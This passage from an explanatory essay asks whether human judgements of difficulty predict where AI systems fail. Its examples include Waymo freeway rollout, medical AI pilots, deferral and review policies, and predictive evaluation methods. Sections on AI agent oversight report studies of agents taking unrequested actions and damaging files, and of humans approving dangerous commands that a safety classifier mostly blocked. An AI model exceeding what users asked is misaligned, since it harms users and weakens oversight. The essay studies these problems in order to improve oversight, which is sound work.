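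Expanding in stages partly worked. Waymo found a serious weakness while the service was still limited, and it reported no injuries or collisions from the November encounter with roadworks. But the repair did not fix the problem. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a department spokesman points out that the November incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

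Years of driving on city streets had not shown how the cars would handle freeway roadworks either. Waymo used the same software and sensors on freeways as in cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), and its cars had often met cones and closed lanes in town. The fault was partly in how the software weighed roadworks against other freeway hazards, and city driving gave it little practice at that. California also did not accept Waymo's overall record as sufficient evidence, although IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) had found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers in four cities.

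### Why freeways came after streets

Waymo would have gone driverless on freeways first if it had ordered its stages by how easy the roads look. Several other factors could explain the order it chose.

Speed makes failures worse because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car has nearly seven times as much at 65 mph as at 25 mph. Highways are simpler to navigate than city streets, but a crash at 10 or 20 mph is less likely to cause a major injury, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Tesla, a Waymo competitor, was also more cautious at highway speeds. In November 2025, its robotaxis in Austin carried a monitor in the passenger seat on city rides but in the driver's seat on rides that used highways, according to Insurance Journal.

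Demand is a simpler explanation. Almost every taxi ride starts and ends on an ordinary street, so a taxi that could drive only on freeways would be useless, while one that avoids them is just slower. Lorries, by contrast, do much of their work on long stretches of highway. Aurora, which automates lorries, began running them without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, six months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Aurora soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at a manufacturer's request. Waymo had closed its own lorry project in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

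Demand therefore explains well why streets came first, but it doesn't explain the five years without freeways that followed. Riders had good reason to want freeways. Waymo estimated that using one could make a trip from Phoenix's airport to northern Scottsdale 50% faster.

The lack of a safe place to stop may explain more of the delay. When an automated car can't continue, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one, because Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during San Francisco's power cut. Such a stop mostly causes a traffic jam in a city, but on a freeway it risks a rear-end crash, so Waymo's cars aim to leave the freeway before pulling over. Waiting for remote help is also harder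 on a freeway, since a car at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds.

When people judge how hard a road is, they may overlook whether it has places to stop, because a driver who is unsure what to do on a freeway rarely has to stop and call for advice.

The dates suggest that removing the driver was the main obstacle. Waymo's cars could use freeways under supervision more than a decade before the public could take driverless rides there. The severity of freeway crashes, the difficulty of stopping safely and the difficulty of proving safety would each produce that gap, and the published record is not enough to separate their effects. Waymo also limited its driverless rides to streets for years, unlike the manager in Dreyfuss and Raux's theorem, who cannot settle on partial use. Some of this evidence comes from Waymo's own statements at its launch, when it had good reason to present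 a long delay as prudence, but the order of the stages is a matter of record.

### The UN rule on automated lane keeping

The first international regulation for automated driving, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), initially allowed automated systems only on the kind of road that Waymo left until last. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without input from the driver, who must take over when asked. The original version, which came into force in January 2021, allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. That version was meant for traffic jams and other slow traffic, according to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*.

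The regulation and Waymo chose different roads, but both started at low speed, as one would expect if the severity of a crash mattered more than the simplicity of the road. Under the regulation, a driver also had to be present to take over, and the system had to be able to stop the car if the driver did not respond. Stopping in lane is far less dangerous in a traffic jam than in fast traffic.

The UN regulation allows for situations that might be too much for the system, even on an otherwise simple motorway. It lists roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency or police vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry among the likely events in which the system must hand over to the driver. Waymo's freeway troubles in 2026 involved roadworks and police cars, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over.

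An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. At the higher speed, the sensors must recognise a stopped vehicle from much further away. A car that decelerates steadily at 5 metres per second squared needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. That is about 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, before counting any time to react. The regulation therefore ties the system's top speed at any moment to the capability of its sensors and the surrounding conditions.

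Results from the first stage could not have played much part in the decision to expand. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that Germany proposed the increase in September 2020, four months before the original regulation took effect, and that most of the delegations that spoke were rather supportive. The UN adopted the amendment in June 2022. It said, in a statement that Rocking Robots reproduces, that the change built on experience in various countries. But Mercedes-Benz, the first company with an approved system, had only started selling it in Germany that May. Engineers had test results, but very few ordinary drivers had used such a system in slow traffic when the UN approved its use at higher speeds.

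The regulation's introduction does not explain why motorways were chosen. It does mention the complexity of evaluating the safety of such systems, which is a concern about proving that they are safe. Excluding pedestrians and cyclists both simplifies the driving and removes the people a crash would hurt most, so the choice could reflect perceived ease or a wish to limit harm.

The same UN forum took a different approach in the global rules for fully driverless systems that it approved in June 2026. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, calls the rules "use-case agnostic", meaning that they are not written for one particular use such as motorway driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show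 that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and must monitor it after release.

These rules use human ability as a standard the system must meet, not as a forecast of what it can do. A regulator requires a car to stop for roadworks because any competent driver would, and the manufacturer has to show by tests that it does. That a situation is easy for people then becomes a reason to test it, whereas someone who assumed it was also easy for the machine would see a reason to skip the test.

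### How engineers write an operational design domain

SAE J3016 defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a vocabulary for listing these conditions, sorted into scenery, such as types of road, junctions and temporary structures; the environment, including weather, dust or smoke, light and connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle's own motion. An engineer states which conditions are inside and outside the domain, and can make one condition depend on another. The domain of an imaginary robotaxi might include paved streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night and in rain up to 5 mm an hour, but restrict the vehicle to 30 mph in fog and exclude snow.

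A driving instructor would recognise most of these categories. Connectivity is an exception, since people don't need a mobile signal to cross a junction. This familiarity doesn't prove that the engineers assumed that what is hard for people is hard for the car, because the company also has to be able to map a boundary, the car has to detect it and a police officer has to be able to check it. "No driving in snow" meets these requirements better than "no driving in scenes unlike the training data", even if the second would match the car's failures more closely.

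Of the categories, speed has the clearest link to machine difficulty, because it determines how far ahead the sensors must see and how quickly the software must decide. Speed also mattered in Waymo's flooding recall, since the defect NHTSA describes affected cars on faster roads. When Waymo temporarily tightened its weather limits, it based the change on a failure it had observed rather than on a guess about what would be hard for the car.

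Other failures would have been difficult to exclude with any of these categories. The school-bus fault appeared after the software changed, on roads and in weather where an earlier version had behaved properly. In the San Francisco power cut, the trouble came from the number of traffic signals that went dark at once. An operational design domain could limit the number of cars per remote worker, but someone would have to think of including that limit.

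ISO 34503 includes roadworks, so a company can exclude them on paper from the conditions in which its cars may operate. But roadworks appear overnight, and the car has to detect them. If it doesn't, it also can't detect that it has left its operational envelope, and the exclusion gives no protection. Waymo's recall partly dealt with this by improving how the company identifies planned closures before a car reaches them.

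These cases show that familiar categories can miss important failures, but not what proportion they miss. Working that out would require companies to publish failures per mile for each category, and Waymo does not break down its public crash figures even by time of day.

### Normal X-rays and repeat prescriptions

Some medical systems also start with the easy cases. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. At each hospital, Oxipit plans for the software to analyse past X-rays first, then write reports that radiologists check, and finally report normal X-rays on its own.

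Radiologists cannot use their judgement of difficulty to select normal X-rays for a system to start with, even though these sound like the easy ones, because nobody knows that an X-ray is normal until somebody has read it. The software has to select them through its own analysis, as it did in the Danish study.

The steps are also much smaller than the one from streets to freeways. The past X-rays come from the same hospital as those the software will report later, and usually from the same machines and similar patients. If the software clears 3,000 of them without a serious miss, the rule of three puts the rate of such misses below about one in 1,000. The hospital can reasonably apply that figure to next month's X-rays, but should not apply it to a children's clinic.

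Oxipit has estimated that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care show no abnormality, so reporting them automatically would save radiologists a lot of work. The lower labour cost would be reason enough for hospitals to automate these reports, even if normal X-rays were no easier than others for people or for the software.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals relies more on a sense that some work is routine. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The system handles only renewals, so a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections for safety reasons. The law also affected the pilot's scope, because the state had to relax its usual rules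 for the trial and federal law tightly controls many of the excluded drugs.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class on its own. Counting each class separately is sensible, since success with one kind of drug may not carry over to another. But even if the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, and had noticed every error there was to find, that would rule out only error rates above 1.2%. At an error rate of 1.2%, 10,000 further renewals would include 120 mistakes.

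The company also gave regulators results from 500 urgent-care cases, in which it said the AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Using these results to support renewals assumes that a system that can choose a treatment for a new illness can also renew an old prescription, because renewal is easier for a doctor. But an urgent-care patient arrives with a complaint to investigate, while the danger in a renewal is that the patient does not think to mention a change since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys. The urgent-care results do not measure how often the system would discover such changes.

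## Deciding which outputs humans check

The doctors' review of prescription renewals in Utah is temporary, but many organisations will want people to keep checking some of the output for as long as a system runs, and must choose which part. Under the third premise, they send people the cases that look hard and let the easy-looking ones through.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate", along with monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. The leftover tasks fall to people because designers couldn't automate them, not because people are good at them, so some may be easy for a person and others very hard.

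An operator usually has to take over from a machine when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation. But someone who has spent months watching the machine has had no practice and may have become worse at the job. It is also odd to ask the operator to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

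### A fixed number of checks

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims, of which people find 800 easy and 200 hard. The system gets 5% of the easy claims wrong (40 errors) and 10% of the hard ones (20 errors). A reviewer has time to check 200 claims and catches 80% of the errors in them.

| Claims the reviewer checks | Errors among them | Errors caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of the easy claims | 10 | 8 |
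| 200 claims picked at random | 12 | about 10 |
| The 200 hard claims | 20 | 16 |
| The 200 claims that a good error score ranks highest | 40 | 32 |

Checking the hard claims is clearly better than checking at random, so a company with no other information should do it. This still leaves 44 errors, 40 of them in unchecked easy claims. If the company also had a score that placed 40 of the errors in its top 200 claims, choosing by human difficulty instead would catch only half as many errors as checking those 200.

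These figures treat all errors as equally bad. The value of a check is really

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that the reviewer notices) × (cost of the error)

and human difficulty is at best a guide to the first factor. Suppose an error on an easy claim costs $300, perhaps because the payment goes out at once, and an error on a hard claim costs $100. Checking the hard claims now saves $1,600. Checking 200 easy ones saves $2,400, and checking at random saves about $2,240, so human difficulty has become worse than chance. The score would save at least $6,400, because no more than 20 of its 40 errors can be on hard claims.

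The second factor can also reverse the order. If the reviewer notices 90% of errors on easy claims but only 30% on hard ones, checking 200 easy claims catches nine errors and checking 200 hard ones catches six. This is a realistic worry, since Zhou and colleagues found that people who recognised a question as hard were no more likely to reject the answer.

### Handing cases to a person

Deferral means giving a person the whole case to decide, rather than an answer that they check and may leave unchanged. The simplest rule for when to defer is a confidence threshold. For example, if a wrong answer costs $100, a person's time costs $5 per case, and the person is always right, the system should defer every case where its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

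Sending people the outputs in which the AI is least confident doesn't account for which cases people get wrong. Suppose an AI system has a 70% chance of reading one scan correctly and an 85% chance of reading another correctly, while a radiologist has a 60% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The radiologist has time to read only one. A confidence rule would send the radiologist the first scan, giving an average of 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.45 correct readings. Sending the second instead would give 0.70 + 0.99 = 1.69.

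"Learning to defer" is a family of methods for finding the second kind of hand-over. A program is trained on past cases, using the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer, to learn where the AI and the person each tend to fail. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the aim as minimising a loss that penalises both prediction errors and human intervention. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) explains that developers can train the AI system and the deferral rule together, or train only the rule for a finished system. The second option suits an organisation that has bought its AI system.

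How hard a case is for people should help determine which outputs they check, but only as a predictor of their own errors, not the machine's. The best cases to hand over are those that the machine is likely to get wrong and people find easy. A manager who sends people all the cases that people find hard may be sending them the ones where they can help least.

Sometimes a person and an AI system should decide a case together. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the correct answer depends on two pieces of information. The AI sees one, such as a patient's vital signs, and only a doctor can obtain the other, such as the history the patient tells. The AI alone is right half the time. A deferral rule, which gives the case to either the AI or the doctor, can only choose between two decision-makers with incomplete information. Giving the AI what the doctor learns would make it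 right every time.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with two practical problems. Experts can take only so many cases at once, as Waymo found during San Francisco's power cut, and nobody finds out whether an unreviewed answer was right. A company that reviews only low-confidence answers therefore learns nothing about how often the confident ones are wrong. It could find out by also checking a random sample of confident answers. A sample of 300 without an error would rule out an error rate above about 1%.

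If humans check only a system's low-confidence outputs, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model labelled software tools by what they can do, such as deleting files or spending money, so that a user's ban on deletion would cover every tool that deletes. With these labels, bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Referring low-confidence labels to the user reduced this only to 11%, because most of the mistaken labels had high confidence. The referrals also raised the share of harmless tools held up from 4% to 7%.

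The hand-over can also work and the person can fail, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus in Austin.

### Mammograms sorted by risk score

The largest test of using a machine's score to decide how much human attention a case gets has been in breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

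*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That lowers the average number of readings per woman from two to about 1.1, which is consistent with the 44% cut in reading work reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

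The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. The lower rate could be due to chance. The evidence for improved sensitivity is stronger. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Radiologists thus did a little over half the work, and there was no sign in the trial that they missed more cancers. This is strong evidence that a machine's score can safely direct human attention. However, the sorting and the marks on the images were tested together, so the marks may account for much of the extra detection. The trial also had no group of women whose mammograms were sorted by how hard they looked to a radiologist, so it cannot show that the score works better than human judgements of difficulty. That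 comparison would be hard to run because, as with normal X-rays, somebody would have to read each image before it could be sorted.

The score estimates the risk of cancer, not the chance that the AI is wrong. A cancer that the system rates as low risk gets one reader instead of two. The cancer that scored 0.087 in Lewis and colleagues' study could have been such a case. MASAI kept a radiologist on every mammogram, so it did not test the effect of removing the last radiologist.

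Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used an AI score to add human review. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it. This did better than two radiologists alone. It guards against the opposite danger, that a hard case looks easy to people.

### What radiologists do with AI advice

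A person who checks an AI system's answer may combine it badly with their own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists (227, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so, although they contained useful information.

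Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is six times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If this is new evidence, the odds become 6 to 4, or a 60% chance, and a radiologist who moves only to 30% has underweighted it. But if the AI was responding to the same faint shadow that made the radiologist suspicious, 60% is too high because the radiologist has already counted most of that evidence.

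The two mistakes push in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out, because a radiologist can ignore the AI on a scan where it has something to add and follow it on one where it doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

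*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study in Singapore, fits the finding about underweighting. It compared readers by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. The AI alone scored 0.93, while junior trainees using it scored 0.86 and senior trainees 0.88, so both groups would have done better by copying it. The problem does not arise everywhere, since radiologists in MASAI who used AI support found more cancers than those who didn't.

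### Watching a system that rarely fails

The reviewer in the insurance example caught 80% of the errors in the outputs they checked. People who supervise reliable machines do much worse. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a machine properly once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Tesla's Autopilot recall concerned the same problem.

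Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. The agent asked for permission before each command, and partway through the session the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

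An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). A person had refused only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a disaster would have done them no harm, and developers may be more careful with their own files. The comparison also does not show how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Even so, if the insurance reviewer caught errors at the testers' rate, checking the 200 claims with the highest scores would find only about five of the 60 errors, whereas an attentive reviewer would find eight by checking only easy claims.

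Sorting outputs for review might also help people stay alert. In the insurance example, 6% of randomly chosen claims contain an error, compared with 10% of hard claims and 20% of claims selected by score, so the reviewer would find errors more often. Bainbridge advised against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Better sorting lets the reviewer see errors more often without adding any. None of the experiments described here tested whether this improves attention.

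Human checking is hardest where a system almost never fails. People who see a hundred harmless requests for every dangerous one learn to approve. If the system is also most reliable on tasks that people find easy, its rare failures on those tasks will occur where supervisors are least attentive, even when the organisation has assigned somebody to watch.

### What users of AI agents check

Millions of people who use agents now face a version of the insurer's problem, and their choices can be compared with the third premise. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read files than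 do other things. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control.

Practitioners mainly described judgements about stakes and surprise. Difficulty also plays some part, since the complexity of the task affected how closely they supervised an agent. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time.

Usage records also suggest that people do not give harder tasks more attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give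 agents more freedom. Within Claude Code, however, people interrupted the agent more often on complex tasks.

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which could be a better use of their time. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

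In other data too, it is hard to tell sensible trust from carelessness. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality.

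Users can also set rules in advance, which ought to spare them from deciding while tired or busy. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these, while people who first wrote a rule for each type of action (allow, ask or never) blocked about 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

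Participants who reviewed each action separately allowed 88% of unrequested calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of unrequested public posts about the user's travels. Their decisions again depended on how much harm an action seemed likely to do.

Requests that look harmless can mislead reviewers, just as tasks that look easy can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request lacked information they needed. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

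The third premise, as stated, is mostly wrong for these users. They decide what to check based on how much seems to be at stake, what surprises them, habit, and how many requests they can tolerate reading. Mammography programmes that use MASAI's method decide based on a machine's score. But the evidence covers few kinds of work, and insurers or banks that sort cases by how complicated they look may behave as the premise predicts.

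In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so users now make fewer of these choices themselves. The classifier is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, so it too sorts actions by stakes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

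### Oversight duties in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also bases human oversight on the stakes. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for sorting job applications, assessing credit and supporting many medical decisions. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

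The Act mostly lets organisations decide which outputs a person checks. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses are exempt. The law requires this double reading, which is also used in breast screening, because a false match can do serious harm, however easily people recognise faces.

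The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic opposes any rule requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would bear some of the burden of such a rule, but the testers' 13.6% supports its argument. People could comply with the rule by approving actions without reading them.

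EU data protection law adds another way to select cases. When a company fully automates a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, the person affected can generally demand that a human review it. Complaints can expose a mistake on a case that everyone thought was easy, such as a mix-up between two people with the same name. They won't expose mistakes that benefit the applicant, because someone who is wrongly given a loan has little reason to complain.

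Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The testers in the Claude Code experiment knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and more than four in five still approved the dangerous command.

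## Predicting AI failures without relying on human difficulty

Forecasting a system's failures without relying on human judgements of difficulty might be a better remedy than warning overseers about automation bias. If organisations could get such forecasts before deployment, the argument's last premise, that testing does not correct the error in time, would be false.

An average test score does not predict whether an AI will succeed on a particular task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that figure does not show whether it is more likely to solve the easiest problem than the hardest.

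### Demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates the chance of success on each question separately. Several of these researchers had worked on the 2024 study that found no safe operating region in language tasks.

The first step is to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, where 5 also covers anything higher. Eleven scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. A written rubric describes each level and gives three examples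 of it. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

The system under test then answers all the questions. To measure its ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the system's success rate against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3. It fails about half of the questions at that level, so this score does not mean that it is safe up to level 4.3.

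The last step is to train an "assessor", a small program that takes the nineteen numbers for a question and estimates the chance that one particular system will answer it correctly. The main version is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Training one took four seconds on an ordinary processor. Unlike deferral by confidence, an assessor can give its estimate before the system answers.

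### One question worked through

In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues use the formula from the children's tests to calculate a system's chance of success on one scale as 1/(1 + *e*^(*d*−*a*)), where *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the question's demand. For example, the formula could be applied to a hypothetical system with an ability of 4 on every scale, answering one of the rated questions, a medical one about a 58-year-old man.

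| Demand | Scales with this level | Chance of success on each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences, including medicine | 27% |
| 4 | Natural sciences | 50% |
| 3 | Understanding text, logical reasoning, unusualness | 73% |
| 2 | Six scales, including quantitative reasoning | 88% |
| 1 | Expressing the answer, knowing what one does not know | 95% |
| 0 | Five scales, including spatial reasoning | 98% |

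The profile suggests why the system might fail. It reads and reasons well enough for this question, but probably knows too little medicine.

One way to combine the 18 chances into a single forecast is to take their geometric mean (the eighteenth root of their product), which is about 81% without the adjustment for guessing. The same rule gives 96% for a question about population, which has no demand above 2. The population question should get the higher forecast, but 81% looks far too high for a question that needs more medical knowledge than the system has, because the other 17 scales pull the average up. A trained assessor can learn from the system's record which shortfalls are enough to make it fail.

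### Accuracy on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The most capable was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. They paired questions that a model had got right with questions that it had got wrong. An assessor's score is the percentage of pairs in which it predicted a higher chance of success for the question the model got right, so guessing would score 50%. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

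| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| A language model trained on the question text | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 73% | 70% | 70% |

For the last two columns, the researchers withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from the assessor's training, which is closer to what a deployer faces. Predictions based on the demand scales are less accurate in these tests, but they lose less accuracy than those of a language model trained on the text of the questions.

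Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the paper are 88% and 87%, but these are shares of pairs ranked correctly on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, they fall to 83% and 82%.

A deployer also needs the assessor's predicted probabilities to be accurate. If an assessor gives the system a 90% chance of success on each of a thousand questions, the system should get about 900 right. The average gap between forecast and result was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Errors of that size are small enough for estimating how a system will do on a large batch of work, but too large for establishing a safe operating region, where the failure rate might have to stay below 1%.

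The method is also weakest on easy tasks, where failures would mislead a deployer most. The researchers excluded benchmarks on which the best models already scored 75% or more, to avoid too many trivial questions. None of the remaining questions had a demand of zero on every scale. An assessor trained on them has seen few of the simple requests common in everyday work.

Zhou and colleagues note that two very similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same ratings, even if a model answers them differently. An assessor would therefore normally miss the 2024 study's finding that wording affects how models answer simple additions, and more data would not solve this further problem.

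### Human difficulty in eighteen parts

One objection to the demand scales is that their levels are still perceived difficulty, split into parts and estimated by a language model. A question's level depends on how many people it would take to be 95% sure that at least one of them answers it correctly. Level 0 takes one person, level 1 takes ten, level 2 takes a hundred, and so on up to 100,000 at level 5. This implies that about 3% of people could answer a level 2 question and about 0.3% a level 3 question. The researchers did not measure these shares. They used education statistics as a guide for the knowledge scales and extended the pattern to the other scales as a rule of thumb.

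The defence is that human difficulty only supplies the units, while the system's own results determine its ability on each scale. If a model fails spatial questions that most people can answer, its spatial ability comes out low, and so do the forecasts for other spatial questions. This could correct the kind of error the puzzle study exposed, where a single scale of human difficulty put mazes and arithmetic in the wrong order for the models. With separate scales for spatial and quantitative reasoning, a model can be weak on one and strong on the other. The scale for unusualness rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests, so it isn't really about people either.

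Comparing the demand scales with a single overall difficulty rating supports this defence, but less than it first seems to. The scales' advantage shrinks from 11 points on familiar tasks to 5 on new benchmarks. For the six reasoning models among the 15, the advantage on new benchmarks averages only about 1.5 points, and for two of them the single rating did slightly better. Leading models now reason before they answer, so those six are the better guide to current systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models, which a larger collection could fix.

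The single rating was also GPT-4o's estimate of how hard a question was. Li and colleagues found that such estimates match students' results poorly, so the scales have not been shown to predict AI failures better than measured human difficulty does.

Predictions based on several human scales can thus account for a system's weakness at a whole kind of task, provided one of the scales describes that kind. They cannot distinguish between two questions with the same ratings. For example, changing the numbers in the puzzle about Alice's siblings greatly changed GPT-4's accuracy, even though the puzzle's demands stayed the same. To predict that change, someone would first have to discover what causes the errors and then rate questions on it.

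Using a language model to apply the rubrics seems to be a smaller problem. Five of the researchers rated 900 examples, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to rate the questions instead, the forecasts were almost as accurate. The method therefore does not depend on one particular model, although different language models could still make the same rating errors.

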